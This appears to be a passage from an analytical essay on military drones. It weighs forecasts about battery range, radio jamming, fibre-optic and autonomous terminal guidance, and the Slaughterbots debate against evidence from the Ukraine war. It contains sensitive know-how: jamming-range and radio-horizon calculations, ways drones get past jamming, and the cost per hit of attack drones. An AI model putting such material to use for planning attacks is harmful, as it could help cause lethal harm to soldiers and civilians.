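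Adding battery brings diminishing returns because the drone has to lift the extra weight. *Flying batteries* (2019) shows that hover time peaks when the battery makes up two-thirds of the total weight, and that any more battery shortens the flight. For the example quadcopter, the peak comes with a 1.4-kilogram battery, which is nearly five times as heavy as the original but raises hover time only from 42 minutes to about 65.

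The sceptics were therefore right about the physics. But the example drone could carry half a kilogram about 21 kilometres, well beyond the 1 to 8 kilometres the forum commenter gave for consumer drones. The commenter's figure probably reflected radio range and the need to fly home more than the battery.

### How the range grew

The small Switchblade could fly 5 kilometres, and Jajcay's FPV team was still working within mortar range in 2024 and 2025. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian crews were using the cheap Molniya to hit vehicles 20 to 50 kilometres behind the front by the summer and autumn of 2025, after developers fitted it with fibre-optic control and target-finding systems. Satellite links extended its range to as much as 100 kilometres in January 2026.

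Ukraine's Hornet has a longer range, up to 200 kilometres with a 5-kilogram warhead, and costs about $5,000, according to the Kyiv Independent. Russia's Lancet X-51, with a similar range and warhead, costs around $68,000. In May, Ukraine's Azov Corps released footage of Hornets hunting supply vehicles up to 160 kilometres behind the front.

Amir (2026) reports in *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* that the Vyriy 15, an FPV drone in the $500 class, hit Russian supplies 110 kilometres away, a sixfold increase in range. At the efficiency that Patnaik and colleagues simulated, and with batteries that store 240 watt-hours per kilogram, even a multicopter made entirely of battery would fly only about 105 kilometres. The Vyriy 15 must have had better cells, a more efficient airframe or a tailwind, or been carried part of the way by another aircraft, or the reported distance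 is wrong.

These longer flights have made areas farther behind the front unsafe. President Zelensky said in May 2026 that Ukraine was making twice as many strikes beyond 20 kilometres as in March, and four times as many as in February. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia used to keep its depots and command posts 60 to 80 kilometres back but had moved them to 100 or 120 kilometres, and sometimes into Russia itself. Some of this change is due to drones too big to count as small, such as the FP-2, which carries a 107-kilogram warhead.

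### Better batteries or different drones

Hambling, the journalist who expected small drones to conquer the world, acknowledged their battery problem in *Unmanned Future*, a book extract from about 2015: "What they do is great; the only problem is the batteries." He hoped new chemistry would solve it. The best car batteries then stored about 240 watt-hours per kilogram, and one British company planned to reach 500 by 2018 with lithium-sulphur cells. Hambling thought such cells could extend the flight time of the Raven, a hand-launched American reconnaissance drone, from 90 minutes to around six hours within a few years.

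Ordinary drones have not improved nearly that much. Common drone batteries still stored about 240 watt-hours per kilogram in 2019, although that figure is for a different type of cell, so drone batteries may have improved somewhat. In 2011, *Development of a Cost-efficient Autonomous MAV for an Unstructured Indoor Environment* estimated that a strictly optimised multicopter could fly for about 45 minutes. ARES gave a typical multicopter flight time of 20 to 30 minutes in 2016, and Patnaik and colleagues still gave around 30 minutes in November 2026.

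Changes in the design and the task added much more. The table gives rough multipliers, based on these sources and the worked example.

| Change | Effect on range or flight time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better batteries, 2016–2026 | 1 to 1.5 times | Typical multicopter flight times |
| No return flight | 1.7 to 2 times | Worked example |
| Wings instead of hovering | about 3 times | ARES's endurance figures |
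| Propellers 50% wider, same weight | 1.5 times | Hover formula |
| Launch from a carrier drone | adds the carrier's range | — |

The second row follows from the energy needed per metre. If the example quadcopter drops its half-kilogram load and flies home, it can reach a target about 12.5 kilometres away. If it crashes into the target instead, it can reach one 21 kilometres away. A drone that would carry its load both ways, such as one with a camera, would double its reach by not coming back.

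Wings save energy because the air flowing over them holds the aircraft up, so the motor only has to overcome drag. Larger size also helps a drone stay up longer. By Hambling's figures, the Puma weighs three times as much as the Raven, has twice its wingspan, and flies twice as long.

Better batteries, a one-way flight and wings together multiply range by about eight or nine at most. That is not enough to go from a few kilometres to 100, and much of the difference came from the control link. The satellite link took the Molniya to about three times its average range. Some of those drones may also have carried bigger batteries, but the Institute for the Study of War credits the link. Relay drones also add no energy, but they let a drone use energy that its limited radio range had previously left unused. By September 2026, mesh networks had extended Russian drone control to 175 kilometres, according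 to Militarnyi's *Russia Extends Drone Control Range to 175 km Using Mesh Networks* (2026).

A carrier drone, by contrast, does save the smaller drone's battery, because the FPV starts its flight close to the target. Hambling had proposed this too, with a transport aircraft releasing a fleet of small drones for the last few miles. The carriers used in Ukraine are cheaper than that. Russian forces have used the Molniya-2 to carry FPV drones more than 25 kilometres, and in February 2026 a Ukrainian defence adviser reported the first use of a Gerbera, a larger Russian drone, as a carrier. Ukraine's KARA can carry FPV drones, relay signals, drop bombs or strike a target itself, and costs about $9,900, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's new drone ferries FPV drones deep behind Russian lines*. If a KARA survived ten trips, it would add about $990 to the cost of each, which is more than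 twice the price of a simple FPV drone but far less than the price of a Lancet.

Small drones could always avoid the limits of batteries by burning liquid fuel. Petrol and similar fuels hold more than ten times as much energy per kilogram as the batteries Hambling described. In 2003 an 11-pound model aircraft flew almost 2,000 miles from Newfoundland to Ireland in 38 hours. It carried no warhead, but it showed that a small drone need not be short-ranged. Hambling explained that armies still preferred batteries because engines are noisy, need maintenance and require a supply of fuel. Those drawbacks matter less for a drone that flies only once, like those used in the 2018 attack on Russian bases in Syria.

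The forecast that better batteries would let small drones overcome their limits was mostly wrong, and the forecast that poor batteries would keep them short-ranged was also wrong. Both were based on the assumption that the battery was the main thing that could change.

### What still binds

Most FPV drones can still fly only for a short time, but at the front this is often enough. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in ten minutes, and many targets were within a few kilometres of the pilot. The sceptics' endurance figures could therefore be correct even though the weapon was not marginal.

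Heavier payloads still reduce a drone's range. Ukraine's F5, a small FPV drone with five-inch propellers, carries 1 kilogram and flies 6 kilometres on a fibre-optic cable (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian drone maker is pitching its new five-inch strike FPV*). Its maker compares it to a mortar for an assault squad, and several fit in a rucksack. The designers of the larger FP-2 gave up much of the FP-1's range to fit a heavier warhead.

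Fibre-optic cable makes the problem worse, because the drone has to carry the spool as well as the warhead. The price of a 50-kilometre spool has also risen from around $300 to about $2,500, the Kyiv Independent reports. The new price is seven times that of the cheapest radio-controlled FPV drone.

Weather also reduces range. A headwind of 5 metres a second cuts the range of a drone that cruises at 15 metres a second by a third, and batteries deliver less energy in the cold. A pilot who has to allow for both must plan for shorter distances than those in the worked example.

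Short flight times also stop a multicopter from circling for hours until a target appears. Russian crews have partly solved this by landing the drones, since a drone waiting on the ground uses no energy to stay up. The Institute for the Study of War describes "sleeper" drones that wait beside supply roads, connected by fibre-optic cable, and take off when a vehicle approaches.

The argument is strongest for tiny drones. ARES wrote in 2016 that drones small enough to fit in a palm could have ranges well under a kilometre. Halving every dimension of a drone leaves its battery with only an eighth as much energy, which is why the 2011 study of indoor drones called miniaturisation "a very serious problem". In theory, the power needed to hover falls at least as fast, so the drone would fly just as long if everything else shrank in proportion. In practice, the motors become less efficient, and the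 camera, computer and explosive do not shrink to match. The forum commenter's figure of 100 metres for the range of a $100 micro-drone was therefore reasonable, and the same limit would apply to the palm-sized drones in the film *Slaughterbots*, which they had in mind. But the commenter was wrong to treat bigger drones as too expensive to matter, because Ukrainian factories now build FPV drones with ten-inch propellers for a few hundred dollars.

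## The argument that jamming would stop them

A drone with enough battery to reach a truck 20 kilometres away still needs someone to steer it there. Most small drones are steered by radio, which any army with a suitable transmitter can jam.

### Rifle shots and off-the-shelf software

The Gillis made this argument in their May 2016 article for The Diplomat, writing that simple defences such as "rifle shots and off-the-shelf software" could defeat most of the current generation of drones. Even a country with advanced drones and trained crews would have this weakness, so they doubted that the spread of drones would have lasting effects on international stability. They limited the claim about simple defences to current drones, but they also expected better defences to make better drones harder to build, and thought that electronic warfare was multiplying the weak points in military networks.

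Other analysts focused on the Russian army. A 2017 report for Estonia's military warned that Russia could probably knock out communications across much of the Baltics, according to *The Invisible Russia-Ukraine Battlefield*, a 2024 Wired article. Russia had already used such methods in eastern Ukraine. Military Times reported that before the full-scale invasion, Colonel Ivan Pavlenko of Ukraine's Joint Staff told an American audience that his country had lost nearly 100 drones to GPS spoofing, in which false satellite signals mislead a drone about its position. After the invasion began, The Economist wrote that consumer drones, unlike military ones such as the TB2, lack filters against radio noise, and that Russia "should be able to disable them".

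### How a radio link fails

An FPV pilot depends on two radio links, one carrying commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and a link fails when its receiver can no longer pick out the signal. A drone that stops receiving commands may return to the last place where it had a signal, try to land, or crash.

Distance favours the defender. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the ratio of noise to signal at the drone is:

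J/S = (Pj ÷ Pp) × (dp ÷ dj)²

Here Pj and Pp are the power that the jammer and the pilot's transmitter put into the frequency in use, and dj and dp are their distances from the drone. If the two transmitters are equally powerful and 10 kilometres apart, and the link breaks when noise equals signal, the pilot loses the drone halfway to the target. This assumes the jammer's crew knows the frequency. If they have to spread the noise over a band 100 times as wide as the pilot's signal, the pilot keeps control until the drone is about 900 metres from the jammer.

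The video link has a different weakness. Its receiver is next to the pilot, and the drone's small transmitter has to compete with a jammer that may run off a vehicle or a generator. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen calls video an acute vulnerability for both sides.

The ground can break a link without any jammer. Radio waves at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth curves away, so over smooth ground the maximum range in kilometres is about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. A pilot with an antenna on a 5-metre mast could control a drone 50 kilometres away if it flew at 100 metres, but only 13 kilometres away if it flew one metre above the ground. To be controlled from the same mast at 100 kilometres, a drone would have to fly almost 500 metres up, where air defences can easily detect it. The Gillis limit of roughly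 100 kilometres was therefore reasonable for a drone with no satellite or relay.

Trees and hills shorten these distances. If a 15-metre treeline stands 200 metres in front of the target, a pilot 10 kilometres away loses sight of the last 15 metres of the dive. A second drone that relays the signal from above solves this problem, but the enemy can jam or shoot down that drone too.

### Ten thousand drones a month

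At first Russian jamming was weaker than expected. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute wrote in July 2022 that Russian electronic warfare had been a "no-show". Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* that Ukraine still lost about 90% of the drones it used between February and July. The average quadcopter lasted around three flights and the average fixed-wing drone around six. These figures include drones that Russia shot down as well as those it jammed.

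RUSI's *Meatgrinder* (Watling and Reynolds, May 2023) reports that Russia had deployed electronic warfare systems very densely in the Donbas in 2022. By the spring of 2023, Russia had about one major system for every 10 kilometres of front, usually 7 kilometres behind it, and Ukrainian forces thought that each Russian infantry platoon had at least one anti-drone device. Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, so every two weeks it lost as many as its own companies had built in all of 2022.

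Task & Purpose pointed out that Ukraine had not run out of drones. It could buy cheap replacements. A $2,500 quadcopter that lasts three flights costs about $830 a flight, which is a good price for finding an artillery piece. Losses on this scale would have wiped out any fleet of Reapers within days.

### New frequencies every few weeks

Drone makers moved their radio links to new frequencies, then built radios that hop between frequencies to find clear ones. Jammer makers added detectors that identify which frequencies a drone is using and where the signal comes from. Electronics360 describes this from the perspective of Kvertus, a jammer manufacturer that started with an anti-drone gun and later made backpacks that protect a group of soldiers on the move.

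Neither side's advantage lasts long. RUSI's *Mass Precision Strike* (republished by The Republic of Agora, 2024) estimates that drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to twelve weeks to stay effective, and calls the airframe the least important component. Changing frequency adds little to a drone's price or weight, but an army needs engineers who can keep modifying its drones. It also can't stockpile them for long, because a drone stored for six months will be two to four updates behind the jammers it faces.

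In *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), an analyst who trains pilots for a Ukrainian National Guard unit said that many Russian jammers could now cover almost the whole spectrum, but could not run all day and night because Russian units were short of power and people. Jammer crews usually found out who was flying before switching on. A skilled pilot could therefore hit the target on the first attempt, before the jamming started, but a second attempt would be much harder.

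Jamming also hampers the side that uses it. According to *Fighting flight*, an article in The Economist, jammers use a lot of power, interfere with friendly radios and reveal their own position. Soldiers often use a $7,000 spectrum analyser to decide when to turn one on. Watling's 2025 study for RUSI reports that units have to coordinate jamming even within a platoon, and that assaults can fail when they don't. Ukrainian units jam heavily just before and during an assault. Their own FPV drones work badly then, so they rely more on unguided artillery. An army that depends on drones for most of its firepower would weaken itself by jamming like this all the time.

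### A cable instead of a radio

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and commands and video travel through the cable as light. There is no radio link to jam, and the picture stays clear all the way to the ground. Soldiers used a few in 2022, and UNITED24 Media dates their active use to 2024. A Russian model called Prince Vandal appeared that August. Russia was the first to introduce fibre-optic drones on a large scale, and a disproportionate share of its early strikes with them took place in Kursk, the Russian region that Ukraine had invaded. The Atlantic Council argues that they helped make Ukraine's position there unsustainable before it withdrew in March 2025.

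Ukraine then tried to catch up. According to Euromaidan Press, its army received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through state contracts in 2025, about 31,000 a month, and more than 92% of that number in the first four months of 2026, or over 86,000 a month. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), a National Guard drone officer estimated that the state still directly met at most a third of units' demand.

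*20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones that the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The Guard's share is probably higher than the whole army's, since state deliveries in early 2026 would cover only about a fifth of the 450,000 FPV drones that Ukraine launched in June. Volunteers and a scheme that rewards units for confirmed strikes supply more. A Ukrainian operator in Kharkiv region told a telethon in May that 90% of Russian attack drones there flew on fibre (Gwara Media, 2026), though this is one soldier's impression of one sector.

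The fibre-optic cable makes a drone larger, heavier and slower, and so more exposed to gunfire and nets, as the analyst Samuel Bendett told CEPA. In the same article, Ukrainian soldiers complained of limited range and long preparation. Range has since improved. Russian spools in Kharkiv region grew from 20 or 30 kilometres in 2025 to 50 in 2026, and a Chinese company now sells reels of up to 100 kilometres in Russia (Safronov, 2026, *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*). In November 2026 Russia stepped up its use of fibre-optic Molniya drones, which fly at about 50 metres and are hard to detect, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

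Defenders can still attack the drone, the cable or the pilot. Russian soldiers reportedly brought down one Ukrainian drone by cutting its cable with scissors. RUSI notes that an enemy can find and strike pilots who use fibre, and that attacks on pilots in general have pushed them further from the front, which shortens their drones' useful reach. Gunfire, the other threat in the Gillis warning, therefore matters more against a drone that nobody can jam.

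### Software for the last kilometre

The other way around jamming is to let the drone finish the attack without the pilot. The pilot flies close and selects a target on the screen, and software then keeps the drone pointed at that part of the image even if the link fails. In an early example, reported in The Decoder's *Ukraine conflict*, the Ukrainian activist Serhii Sternenko posted a video of a drone hitting a Russian tank after jamming had cut its connection.

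A guidance module of this kind costs about $50, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How autonomous drone warfare is emerging in Ukraine* (2026), which also reports a manufacturer's claim that it raises the success rate up to fourfold. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* similarly estimates that autonomous navigation in the last stretch makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, and puts the recognition range in combat at about a kilometre. In the simple example above, where the jammer spreads its noise widely, the pilot lost the link at about 900 metres, so a kilometre would be just enough for the module to take over in time.

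These multipliers can't apply everywhere. Jajcay's team already hit with 43% of the drones it launched, and tripling that would give 129%. A threefold gain requires a starting hit rate of 33% or less, and a fourfold gain requires 25% or less. The software must therefore help most where jamming is heavy or crews are inexperienced.

Experienced operators are less enthusiastic. One Ukrainian weapons officer told Watling that his pilots would never use this kind of lock while they still had video, because it made them much less effective against most targets. It works better on air-defence systems, antennas and other drones because they have regular outlines. However, a pilot called Mex told Reuters in November 2025 that without it he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away (Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025)). The two accounts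 are consistent, because jamming had made ordinary piloting impossible for Mex.

Adoption of terminal guidance has been slower than its makers hoped. The manufacturer Vyriy and the software company The Fourth Law announced mass production of FPV drones with terminal guidance in September 2025. Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, expected most frontline drones to have similar systems within six to nine months, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. In March 2026 IEEE Spectrum reported that "more than thousands" of modules had gone to the front, a small number for an army that launches hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

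### What jamming costs per hit

The cost per hit is the price of a drone divided by its hit rate. The table uses the $400 FPV drone, the $50 module and the old and new prices of a 50-kilometre spool. Apart from the measured 43%, the hit rates are assumptions chosen to show how the comparison works.

| Drone | Price | Hit rate, aborted missions excluded | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, Jajcay's team | $400 | 43% | $930 |
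| Radio, heavy jamming | $400 | 10% | $4,000 |
| Radio with guidance module, heavy jamming | $450 | 30% | $1,500 |
| Fibre, spool at $300 | $700 | 80% | $875 |
| Fibre, spool at $2,500 | $2,900 | 80% | $3,625 |

Fibre would have been worth buying at the old price, even in Jajcay's sector. At the new price, it barely beats a plain radio drone that misses nine times out of ten, and the guidance module looks much better than either. Soldiers still want fibre, probably because many of their cables are shorter than 50 kilometres and therefore cheaper, and because the module doesn't help a pilot who loses the picture before finding a target. Pilots are also scarce. The National Guard trainer said that it takes at least three months to bring a new one to beginner level, so a failed flight wastes a pilot's time as well as a drone.

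Even the worst figure in the table is far below the price of a GPS-guided shell, which jamming can also throw off course.

### Why flights fail

Jajcay's statistics are the clearest evidence of how much jamming stops. If his team succeeded in 25 of every 100 missions that other units requested, the middle of his range, it must have launched about 58 drones. The other 42 missions never started because of weather, technical faults or interference. Of the 33 drones that took off and failed, jamming stopped more than half, or between 17 and 33. It also kept some of the 42 from starting, so a hit rate that counts only launched drones understates its effect.

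The rest of the failures have more ordinary causes. RUSI lists bad weather, payloads too small for many targets, and the ease of shooting FPV drones down or protecting positions against them. Jajcay's drones often arrived broken. A pilot who loses the video feed may not know whether a jammer or a hill caused it, so the National Guard unit reviews the frequency, altitude and route of flights that lose control and looks for patterns over time.

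Jamming can effectively keep radio-controlled FPV drones out of part of the battlefield, according to RUSI. The Institute for the Study of War judged in August 2025 that air defences and electronic warfare had for three years kept both sides from using aircraft or drones to cut off the area just behind the front. Russia then partly overcame these defences, using fibre-optic drones among other adaptations. A 2016 prediction that jamming would protect supply roads would have been right until about the third year of the war.

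Over the front as a whole, jamming made drones less effective but did not stop them. The Gillis were right that drones were vulnerable to simple countermeasures, and Ukraine's losses in 2022 and 2023 are strong evidence of this, but they were wrong to conclude that vulnerable drones would have no lasting effects. That conclusion makes sense for aircraft that an army needs to get back. If the army expects to lose the drone anyway, jamming only raises the number it has to launch. Ukraine now launches about 45 times as many FPV drones a month as the total number of drones it was losing each month in 2023. Thomas reports former defence minister Fedorov's figure that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes, even though jammers are widespread at the front.

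### Limits that an enemy imposes

Unlike battery capacity, which limits drones everywhere and at all hours, jamming limits them only where an enemy has placed a jammer, supplied it with power and switched it on. Attackers can look for gaps, wait for the jammer's crew to rest, or choose another target. The defender has to keep up the jamming continuously and disrupts its own drones in the process, which does more harm as its army comes to depend on them.

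Solutions to physical limits last longer than solutions to jamming. Wings save energy whatever the enemy does, but a new radio frequency may work for only a couple of months. A forecaster judging a physical limit should therefore ask whether designers can change the task so that the limit matters less. For jamming, the forecaster should ask how much each side's next move costs and how quickly it can make that move. The 2016 forecast treated the defender's advantage at the time as permanent. Treating fibre-optic control as a permanent victory for drones would be the same mistake, since defenders are already turning to nets, guns and attacks on pilots.

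Whether jamming stops drones therefore depends partly on how quickly an army adapts, which the Carnegie Endowment now counts among the core military capabilities. RUSI's interval of six to twelve weeks implies four to nine rounds of updates a year. If an army orders radio-controlled drones on a five-year contract and leaves them unchanged, jamming could stop nearly all of them, much as the sceptics predicted.

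## The dispute over the film Slaughterbots

*Slaughterbots*, a short film that the Future of Life Institute released in November 2017, is about drones that find their own targets. These drones need no radio link, so jamming cannot stop them by cutting them off from a pilot. Because they need no pilot, a handful of people could launch thousands. The dispute over the film differs from those over batteries or price because the film's best-known critic agreed that engineers could build the weapon. He doubted that governments and terrorists would behave as the film showed.

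### What the film shows

The film lasts just under eight minutes. The head of a fictional arms company shows an audience a drone that fits in his palm. It recognises faces, dodges, and carries a small explosive charge, which it fires into a mannequin's head. He says a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the same kind of drone to murder politicians and student activists.

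Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was the main person behind the film. He presented it in Geneva during UN talks on autonomous weapons (Kumar 2017, *FLI November, 2017 Newsletter*). He appears as himself at the end and says that the film shows "the results of integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have" (quoted in Common Dreams 2017). The film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018, according to *Drone Swarms*, a US government publication.

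Crowder (2017) interviewed Russell for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists a few weeks after the film's release. Russell's main concern was scale. Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the work, and he thought killing would scale in the same way once a machine made the decision. He estimated that a good team could build one quadcopter that finds a particular person indoors and hands them a rose "in a few months", and that a miniaturised, mass-produced weapon would take less than two years in a wartime crash programme. The weapon would not need to be very reliable, since a 50% success rate "would be fine".

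The salesman's figure of $25 million to kill half a city is too low. At $400 each, the price of a simple FPV drone today, $25 million buys 62,500 drones, enough to kill half of a city of 125,000 people if each killed one person. In June 2026 Ukraine launched about 17 FPV drones for every Russian casualty it credited to drones, although soldiers are much harder to hit than unprotected civilians. When Crowder asked Russell about the claim that nothing could stop the drones, Russell answered that a salesman would naturally say so, but added that he knew of no effective countermeasures himself.

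### Scharre's four assumptions

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, replied to the film in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in December 2017. In the opening, which appears in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he granted that the film worked well as propaganda but called it "very much science fiction" and a failure as an argument for a ban.

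He accepted that the technology existed. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions that he thought the film needed:

- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones and use them as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

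He judged these "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". He said that something as simple as chicken wire would stop the film's drones. He thought nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, any more than anyone can stop them from driving cars into crowds. But he thought governments could keep them from getting good weapons in large numbers.

When Scharre questioned the first assumption, he must have doubted only that a government would mass-produce tiny drones built for mass killing. He had argued since 2014 that armies should buy cheap drones in bulk.

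### The answer from Russell and his co-authors

Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in the same magazine in January 2018. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reprints long extracts from their reply. The four mainly argued that autonomous weapons are potentially weapons of mass destruction because nobody has to supervise each one, so a few people can launch "essentially unlimited numbers". They called this an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy.

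It is true that if drones don't each need a pilot, the size of an attack depends on money and supply rather than on the number of pilots. But "potentially" leaves open whether anyone will make the weapons in such numbers, whether they will work, and who will get them, which are the points Scharre disputed.

They pointed out that the Switchblade was already in mass production, with a launcher that could fire several at once. They admitted that it needed a radio link, but expected the Pentagon's research to remove that need. In 2016 the US Air Force had released 103 small Perdix drones from three fighter jets, and the drones then coordinated in flight. The drones carried no weapons, but the co-authors could see little reason to fly so many in close formation just for reconnaissance. This is good evidence about the hardware, but Scharre had already conceded that point.

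They based their argument about defences on the Blitz of 1940 and 1941, when Britain had every reason to stop German bombers, yet after 40,000 sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective. The comparison has held up poorly for large drones, because Ukraine has stopped roughly 90% of the slower long-range drones that Russia sends. It has held up better for small drones at the front.

They wrote that mass-produced micro-drones would probably cost less than AK-47 rifles, and that Islamic State could have bought millions with its estimated $2 billion budget for 2015. That price forecast was reasonable, since $2 billion would buy five million FPV drones at $400 each. An armed group with that much money would still need a seller, a way to move the drones, and people who could launch them without being caught.

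Scharre replied in February, saying he wanted only to show readers where the two sides differed, not to argue further. In the opening, which CNAS republished, he wrote that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about how a technology will play out, for reasons that have as much to do with sociology and politics as with engineering.

When Scharre wrote *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), home-made drones had just attacked Russian bases in Syria, and three remote-controlled boats had attacked a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. He expected armed groups to carry out more such attacks, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, and "eventually" with drones that cooperate. He did not think these groups were likely to reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction.

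### How much the drones decide for themselves

The UN talks concern weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Some weapons met that description long before the film. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre noted that armed forces have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s. Once a person switches on the automatic mode, these systems detect and shoot down incoming missiles themselves. There is much less evidence for weapons that select people as targets, as the machines in the film do.

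The first widely reported case comes from Libya in 2020. A UN panel of experts wrote that Turkish-made drones there "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, according to Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021). The panel's report does not make clear whether the drones killed anyone, and their ability to attack without a data link does not show that they ever did so. The Future of Life Institute was less careful when it released a sequel to the film in December 2021. Jones (2021) wrote in *Special Newsletter* that critics had called the original unfeasible and that slaughterbots had since "been used on the battlefield".

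On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published a more specific report, listed by the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that a military unit had tested ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. The drones flew towards the front for about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which software looked for targets and attacked them. Pilots flew other drones over the area afterwards to check the results, and Kokhanovskyy said the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and one truck.

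He was not there, no recording shows the strikes, and he works in the industry that would sell such drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably will not. It describes the ten drones as a small swarm, though nothing in the account suggests that they coordinated. If one drone struck each victim, three of the ten hit. That is a lower rate than the 43% that Jajcay's team managed with pilots, but ten drones are too few for a useful comparison. Kokhanovskyy said that Ukraine never used the method more widely.

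Scharre told 80,000 Hours that drones in Ukraine were mostly remotely controlled and did not really cooperate with each other. In a June essay, Scharre (2026) wrote that most drones are still piloted or use simple automation such as following waypoints, but many Ukrainian ones now have autonomous terminal guidance. Russia is moving in the same direction. *Ukranian Drones* reports that Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that examines captured weapons, found signs of AI-enhanced weapons in downed Russian drones.

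| What the software does | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flies a set route to a point on the map | Home-made drones in Syria, 2018 | Well documented |
| Keeps hold of a target that a pilot chose | Ukrainian FPV drones with guidance modules | Well documented, in wide use |
| Finds and attacks its own target | Libya, 2020; Chasiv Yar, 2024 | A UN report that confirms no deaths; one developer's second-hand account |
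| Coordinates with many other drones | Perdix test, 2016 | Unarmed demonstration; uncommon in Ukraine, according to Scharre |

Russell's claim about scale depends on the third row. Ten thousand drones that each look for their own target would need almost no pilots, even if the drones did not coordinate. Coordination would help them get past defences, which matters more to an army than to someone attacking a crowd.

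Differing definitions make autonomous weapons hard to count. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, whatever delivers the explosive. By that definition, an army could become largely autonomous while pilots still steered every drone. Deen (2026), by contrast, writes in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that autonomous weapons, particularly drones, are increasingly used from Ukraine to civil wars in Africa. Most of those drones have a human pilot, so calling them autonomous makes the future shown in the film seem closer than it is.

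### Mass production, with pilots

Governments have mass-produced small lethal drones, and Ukraine alone may build 8 to 9 million FPV drones this year. These drones differ from the film's in most other ways. Even the small F5 is too big to fit in a palm. Soldiers use them mainly against other soldiers, though Greenwood's map of attacks shows that both the drones and the method work on civilians too. So far, Scharre has been right that no government would build palm-sized drones for massacres. But a reader who concluded from his article that cheap killer drones were science fiction would have been badly misled about the next decade.

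Russell underestimated how many drones an army could fly with human pilots. He told Crowder that someone making a few dozen weapons "may as well" fly them by hand, and that human pilots would become impossible only at tens of thousands. Ukraine launched about 15,000 FPV drones a day in June 2026, nearly all with pilots. If a team launches ten a day, that takes 1,500 four-person teams on duty, or 6,000 soldiers. An army can find that many but a terrorist cell can't, so Russell's argument still holds for small groups that want to launch thousands at once.

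His timetable was a little fast, if the Chasiv Yar story is true. The test took place more than two years after the full-scale invasion and used ten ordinary quadcopters, and no one has reported that they were miniaturised or had face recognition. But Ukraine was not running a crash programme for that particular weapon.

Rich countries have been slower. Scharre wrote in a 2026 essay that the Pentagon's Replicator programme, begun in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but delivered only hundreds. The Pentagon has since committed over $1 billion to buy 340,000 drones by 2027. That is at least $2,900 each, about seven times the price of a simple Ukrainian FPV.

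The spread of piloted drones weakens an argument Russell has relied on. In March 2019 he told Breaking Defense that a working prototype was already possible and that the barrier was mass production, which a treaty could prevent. Ukrainian and Russian factories now mass-produce piloted drones, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover. Many of these drones would need only software and a small computer to work like the film's weapons, and according to Small Wars Journal, armies can send a software update to their units faster than they can write rules for it.

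### Chicken wire

Scharre was right that defences exist. In a 2019 interview with Breaking Defense, he listed jamming, microwaves, nets, other drones and bullets, and mentioned a friend who had shot down an American drone in Iraq in 2005. Ukrainian forces have used most of these defences. Chicken wire was a good guess, since gun crews now shelter under nets.

He called the film's portrayal of people as helpless a "farce", which was too strong. Soldiers at the front expect drones and have jammers, nets and guns, yet drones still cause most of the casualties. People in an ordinary street have none of these defenses, and jamming would not stop a drone that has no link to jam. Russell objected that defensive drones would have to be positioned wherever an attack might come. Ukraine has done something like this with interceptor drones around Kyiv, but against Shaheds, which are far bigger and easier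 to detect than the drones in the film.

Scharre has become more pessimistic about the cost of defense. In a 2026 essay, he says that the United States used about half of its Patriot missiles in the war with Iran, and between 50 and 80% of its THAAD interceptors, which are built to stop ballistic missiles. He welcomes two cheaper American interceptor drones, the Coyote at about $125,000 and the Merops at about $15,000. The Merops makes financial sense against a $35,000 Shahed, but it costs more than 37 times as much as a $400 quadcopter.

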